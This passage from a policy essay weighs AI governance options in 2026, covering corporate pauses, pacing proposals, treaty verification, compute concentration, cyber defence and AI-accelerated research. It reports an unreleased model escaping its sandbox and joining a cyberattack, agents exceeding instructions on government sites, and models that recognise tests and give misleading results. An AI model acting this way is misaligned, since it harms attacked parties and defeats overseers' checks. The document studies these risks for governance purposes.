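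A company can score low without having broken its promise. One with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets no credit, even though there are good reasons to keep security details from attackers. Wang and colleagues conclude that much of what the companies did remains uncertain. They blame vague wording and the lack of any system for monitoring the commitments or informing the public. A company that keeps its promise cannot easily tell whether its rivals have kept theirs, whereas the students in Magdeburg saw how many chips everyone had contributed.

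At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and others joined later. They agreed to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, when Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored them against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%.

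The companies generally did not specify which capabilities would lead them to pause development. Without that threshold, outsiders cannot tell when a company should have paused, so the company can hardly violate its commitment to pause, which is the most important part of its promise.

Some promises also depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause makes sense in a stag hunt, but one careless competitor could then lead several companies to weaken their protections.

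### When OpenAI paused alone

OpenAI has stopped some of its own work without waiting for rivals. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test AI, and was involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In August the company gave a second reason in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which describes preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have crossed the "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's own framework.

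Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI paused training again in late September. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, they found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

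These pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", although it has an interest in saying so. But both pauses followed incidents that were already public and could have led to lawsuits or new laws, so they are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if it alone knew of a problem. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and customers were using a version of Astra by October.

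### From a staff letter to a draft law

In 2026, most proposals to slow AI development came from people inside the industry. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not oblige its signatories to do anything, such as refuse to work on a project.

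In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Altman also warned against concentrating AI power in a few organisations.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. That regulator is a private organisation, but US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker it expels loses its business. An AI company could leave a purely voluntary body and carry on as before.

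On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting, and for national and international standards that complement each other. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead.

President Trump preferred to leave the matter with the companies. The accord that six of them signed at the White House on 29 September has four points, including independent audits and controls to monitor what models can do (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It also covers oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Independent audits would fill a gap that Wang and colleagues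 found in the 2023 commitments, provided the auditors can publish what they find.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further than the accord. It outlines a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

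How far a developer falls behind by waiting depends on which competitors also have to wait. If the law bound every American developer, none would fall behind another. But if the American lead over the nearest Chinese company is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, one 90-day wait would use up half of it, and two would use up all of it.

### Limits on capability and how to measure them

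*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they argued that people need limits on superintelligence to stay in control.

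Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman set out two principles for limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored the rules.

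They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the words that actually come next. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score.

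Groups in the experiments cooperated when they knew exactly what they had to do, which is why a shared number is attractive. But the students also knew that missing the threshold would cost them €15. People would choose where to set a perplexity limit, and a developer could slightly exceed it without anything going wrong, so the developer would have reason to stop only if rivals or a government responded. OpenAI wants to tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, which would at least connect it to a real danger.

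On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model much better at hacking or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

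Kaplan's objection is strong, and arms control offers a precedent. After the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships in 1922, navies competed to build large cruisers instead. A limit based on several measures, including tests of dangerous abilities, would be harder to get around but also harder to agree on. Still, two rivals have now published comparable figures about their models, so they have something specific to negotiate over.

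| Proposal | What it would require if adopted | What its authors have to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Government support for tools to pace AI development | Nothing |
| Amodei's plan, November | Legal duties for frontier developers, including a wait between models | Nothing until a legislature passes it |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, 30 November | Proof of safeguards before a developer passes each limit | Nothing specific, though they said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control |
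| Kaplan's reply, 4 December | Better measures of capability | Nothing further, since Anthropic has already published its figures |

All four proposals leave the developers that wrote them free to continue if others refuse. A developer that sincerely wants joint restraint might propose this, because in a stag hunt it will slow down only if it expects the others to. So might a developer that wants credit for caution and expects no agreement. A conditional promise would help distinguish these motives. For example, Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days as soon as two named rivals made the same promise.

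### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Suppose following safety rules costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of a large developer's $10 billion annual budget but 10% of a newcomer's $200 million budget.

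One answer is that the plan targets frontier developers, so most small companies would avoid its burdens. It would also let officials block Anthropic's own training and put evaluators inside its laboratories, which would be strange if the plan's only aim were to burden others. The waiting period might even hurt the leading developer most, because it would be holding back the strongest model.

These points weaken the charge but do not refute it. A company trying to reach the frontier would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor, and leading developers could influence the tests because they know most about the technology. Legislators could reduce these risks by having public bodies write the tests and pay for smaller developers' testing. Whether Anthropic would profit from a rule is a separate question from whether the rule would make AI safer.

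### Two rivals and a secret about encryption

OpenAI and Anthropic faced a practical test of restraint in late 2026 when each, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they said they had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

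They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and kept their methods secret. They promised more safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards without these weaknesses by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

The unilateralist's curse was a risk here, because either company could have released dangerous information on its own. Neither published its methods, although publishing a spectacular result would have brought prestige. No treaty or AI law specified how to handle such a discovery.

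But secrecy was also in the companies' own interest. Both companies and their customers depend on the encryption that disclosure could have helped people break. Because both had found weaknesses, neither gave up an obvious lead by staying silent. Security researchers also have a long-standing custom of warning those who can fix a flaw before they publish it. In 2008, for example, Microsoft, Cisco and other companies secretly prepared fixes for a flaw in the internet's address system and released them on the same day.

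The government was also closely involved. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration coordinated their statements after a week of confusing warnings, during which the price of Bitcoin plunged. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government communications, had called for faster encryption upgrades. Eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported the call.

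Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded developers that they had committed to responsible conduct in the White House accord. The accord gives him no power to punish them, but officials can use a public promise to pressure a company that wants government contracts and goodwill. The cryptography case is therefore better evidence that companies can cooperate when a government is watching than that they would cooperate when none is.

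The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause. They defended the work, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time and that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". They also did not promise to let outsiders check the new safeguards, accept a penalty if the safeguards failed, or handle future discoveries in the same way. If the next discovery gives one company an advantage over its rival, that company will have much more to gain by acting alone.

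## Whether a rule-breaker can be detected and contained in time

OpenAI and Anthropic reported the weaknesses they found in encryption. A developer that wanted to exploit such a discovery would hide it. To contain a rule-breaker, other governments have to detect the breach, decide what to do and act before it causes serious harm.

A treaty needs detection good enough to convince its members that cheating would fail. Deterrence works only if rivals can see each other's progress before it becomes decisive. Overlapping authorities need time to correct each other's mistakes, and governments that share rules but not values need evidence that both sides will accept. Adaptation doesn't require catching the rule-breaker, but defences must improve as fast as attacks.

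### What outsiders can check

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, states could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool computing power for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, which a treaty on dangerous training would need. Harack and colleagues thought such checks would become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but they were much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons.

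| Method | What it can detect | What it would miss | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Large purchases, and chips that have left their declared site | Secret production, smuggling, and gaming chips nearly as powerful as specialised ones | Partly. Sales estimates exist, but no complete register does |
| Watching data centres from outside | Large sites and roughly how much power they use | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Yes, for large sites |
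| Checking declared training runs | Whether the work at a declared site followed the rules | Work at undeclared sites | No. It needs new equipment and testing |
| Sending inspectors | Hidden equipment and false records in places they can enter | Anything in places they cannot enter | Fairly quickly, once states agree to admit them |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects whose staff stay loyal or afraid | Yes, but nobody can rely on one coming forward |

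*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for hidden data centres. An accurate count of chips also limits how much cheating is possible. If factories have made chips equivalent to 10 million Nvidia H100s and inspectors have found 97% of them, a cheat could have at most the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, unless there is also a secret factory.

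Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations. If larger clusters were equally efficient, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach it in 12 days and 300,000 in about an hour. A training run a thousand times larger than the ceiling would take the 300,000 chips about 39 days, so a yearly inspection would come too late.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues want continuous checks at declared sites. They think measurements of power, heat and network traffic from outside a building would give only clues. Reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, monitoring features in the chips and inspectors on site. If inspectors still could not rule out forbidden work, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off.

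### Checking a training run without reading it

A government won't let a rival's inspectors read its military files, and a company won't let them copy its best model. Harack and colleagues propose getting around this with cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. A commitment reveals nothing useful about a file's contents, but if anyone later changes the file, the string no longer matches.

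The developer's machines would produce commitments for the code and data they use. The developer would later send these files to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Software there would check whether the files matched the commitments, test whether the work had followed the rules, and report only the result.

Checking a sample may be enough to catch large violations. Suppose an inspector tests 50 randomly chosen pieces of a long training run. If 5% of the run broke the rules, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If only 1% did, the chance falls to about 39%.

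Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce trustworthy commitments. Adding new features to chips would take years, partly because nobody can examine a finished chip's whole structure without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think separate devices on the network cables might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, but they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unknown.

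None of this helps with a site that inspectors don't know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed a secret weapons programme, part of which was at a site they visited. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one for lessons about AI.

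Iraq also shows why governments resist inspection. Saddam Hussein obstructed later UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus protecting him. A map of a country's AI chips would similarly help an enemy choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest equipment that would let outsiders monitor chips without learning exactly where they are.

Whistleblowers can reveal what inspectors cannot see, but sometimes too late. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, almost two decades after Israel probably acquired its first weapons. Whistleblowing may become less likely as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

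Advanced AI could weaken the other methods too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI adversaries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. An inspector could therefore confirm that a developer had run the agreed safety test and still learn little about the model.

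### How concentrated computing power is

Verification is easier when few actors have the necessary hardware. The UN panel reported that the United States had about 75% of top AI supercomputing and China 15%. These shares match a 2025 dataset by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who estimated that it covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The figures are therefore good evidence that the United States was far ahead, but they are not a precise or current count.

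Counting all data centres makes the gap look smaller, because many of them hold ordinary servers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at over 24. It also finds that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about an AI data centre without permission. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the Chinese company Huawei's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling units on each building from satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour suggested that the buildings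 were in operation.

They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and estimated the total computing power as equal to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and the top of the interval is about 12%. The images could not show what the chips were computing or for whom.

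*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a finished site, full of Chinese chips, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had partly switched on by July. At full power, it would use several times as much electricity as Horinger. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of Cottier and Bye, who searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's computing power. The accounts may be compatible if most of Z.ai's site was not yet running, but an inspector would need to know whether that was the case.

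Knowing where a chip is also reveals little about who is using it. Chinese companies will have remote access to foreign computing power equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post. That is about 12 times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. A count of chips in China would not include this computing power, although its foreign owners could identify their customers and cut them off.

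The supply of new chips is easier to watch. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, partly because high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is in short supply. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Inspectors could therefore learn a great deal about chip production by monitoring a few memory factories. But a freeze on chip production would preserve the American lead, so China would probably want something in return.

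Any count of AI chips would soon be out of date. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a register that was complete in January would cover only about 30% of the total by the following January unless officials kept adding new chips to it.

### How quickly others catch up

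Few developers can train a leading model, but many people can use one from last year. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and still trail by months. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among recent releases. The gap is larger if it includes the stronger models that leading developers have not released.

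Three months is a short time for a government to prepare, and a government cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Running a large model still requires expensive computers, which limits some users, but renting those computers costs far less than training the model did.

Training costs also fall quickly for any fixed level of ability. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that the company's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In early 2026 he reported matching its performance for about $73. GPT-2 was a weak model, so this drop does not show that anyone can cheaply train a dangerous one.

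Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes a month on 16,000 H100s today. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in about six years the same month-long run would need only 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft treaty would leave unmonitored. If software improved twice as fast, this would happen in about three years.

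Meanwhile, leading developers use the same improvements, along with more chips, to build stronger systems. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2024 that the largest developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives society some time before it spreads. This seems right as long as those developers look for dangerous abilities and report what they find. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 44 countries had state-backed supercomputing clusters by April 2026, so the number of actors who could follow a leader is growing, even if few could overtake it.

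### Whether defenders can keep pace

Cybersecurity is a good test of adaptation because attackers and defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in software.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders access first through Project Glasswing, which restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

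On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders in the programme therefore had about two months' head start, and somewhat longer if the safeguards worked. Outsiders also benefit from the members' fixes but have no say in what they fix first. According to the online essay *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing.

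Two months is useful only if people install the fixes. The available figures, which predate Mythos, suggest that many are too slow:

- Google's security company Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a fix and attackers' use of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023.
- In the first half of 2025, attackers had used nearly a third of the newly exploited flaws tracked by the security company VulnCheck by the day the flaws became public.
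- In its 2025 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of a set of flaws in devices at the edge of their networks. The median time to do so was 32 days.

If attackers start using a flaw after five days and an organisation takes 32 days to fix it, the organisation is exposed for almost four weeks. These figures come from studies of different flaws and years, so this is only an illustration. Finding flaws faster may not help on its own, since attackers can learn where to look from a published fix, and a hospital may have to test the fix before it can safely restart its machines.

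Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and a single automatic update can protect millions of devices. But some repairs remain slow even for the best-equipped companies. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to take until mid-2027 to move their systems away from the encryption in which they found weaknesses. Cybersecurity is also easier than some other kinds of defence, because vaccines, for example, take longer to distribute than software updates.

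### How much time institutions have

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Faster research leaves every institution that might govern AI less time to notice a danger and agree on a response.

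METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

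According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration in AI R&D to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Treaty inspectors would face the same conflict between openness and secrecy.

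Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than two times to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capabilities depend on computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

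Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(work × computing power). If computing power stays constant, doubling the rate takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Because the easiest ideas run out first, she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

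Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12, but this is weak support because people judge their own speed poorly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration keeps feeding on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a reason to prepare for very little time, but it isn't a confident forecast, because experiments may run short of computing power or new ideas may become harder to find. Even without further acceleration, ordinary delays now cover more progress than they used to:

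| Task | Time it takes | Equivalent progress at the old pace, if AI now improves 1.4 times as fast | If it improves 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN framework that António Guterres wants within a year | 12 months | 17 months | 23 months |
| The EU's delay to its high-risk rules | 16 months | 22 months | 30 months |
| Five years of work on verification | 60 months | 84 months | 114 months |

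Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes time. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it probably already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR's reviewers thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. They published this judgement almost four months after that date, even though the company had invited the review.

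The measurements may also become less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Governments could use AI to speed up inspections, find flaws and draft rules, but legislators would still need time to debate, and rival leaders would still need time to decide whether they trusted each other.

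### What would change the comparison

Governments could test some of these uncertainties, for example by asking one skilled team to hide a training run and another to find it.

| Response | A finding that would favour it |
|---|---|
| One binding agreement | Inspectors reliably catch hidden training runs early enough to stop them, without exposing military or commercial secrets |
| Many overlapping authorities | Serious failures stay local long enough for a second authority to notice and correct the first one's mistake |
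| Common rules without common values | Rival governments run the same safety test and accept the result even when it counts against their own developers |
| Rival coalitions and deterrence | Outsiders can see decisive projects coming, and a project takes a long time to recover from sabotage |
| Adaptation without coordination | Losses from attacks stay low after strong models become freely downloadable |

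If the most dangerous projects keep needing enormous data centres, both a treaty and deterrence become more practical. If these projects can eventually run on home computers, both become much harder, and societies will have to rely more on adaptation, whether or not their defences are good enough.
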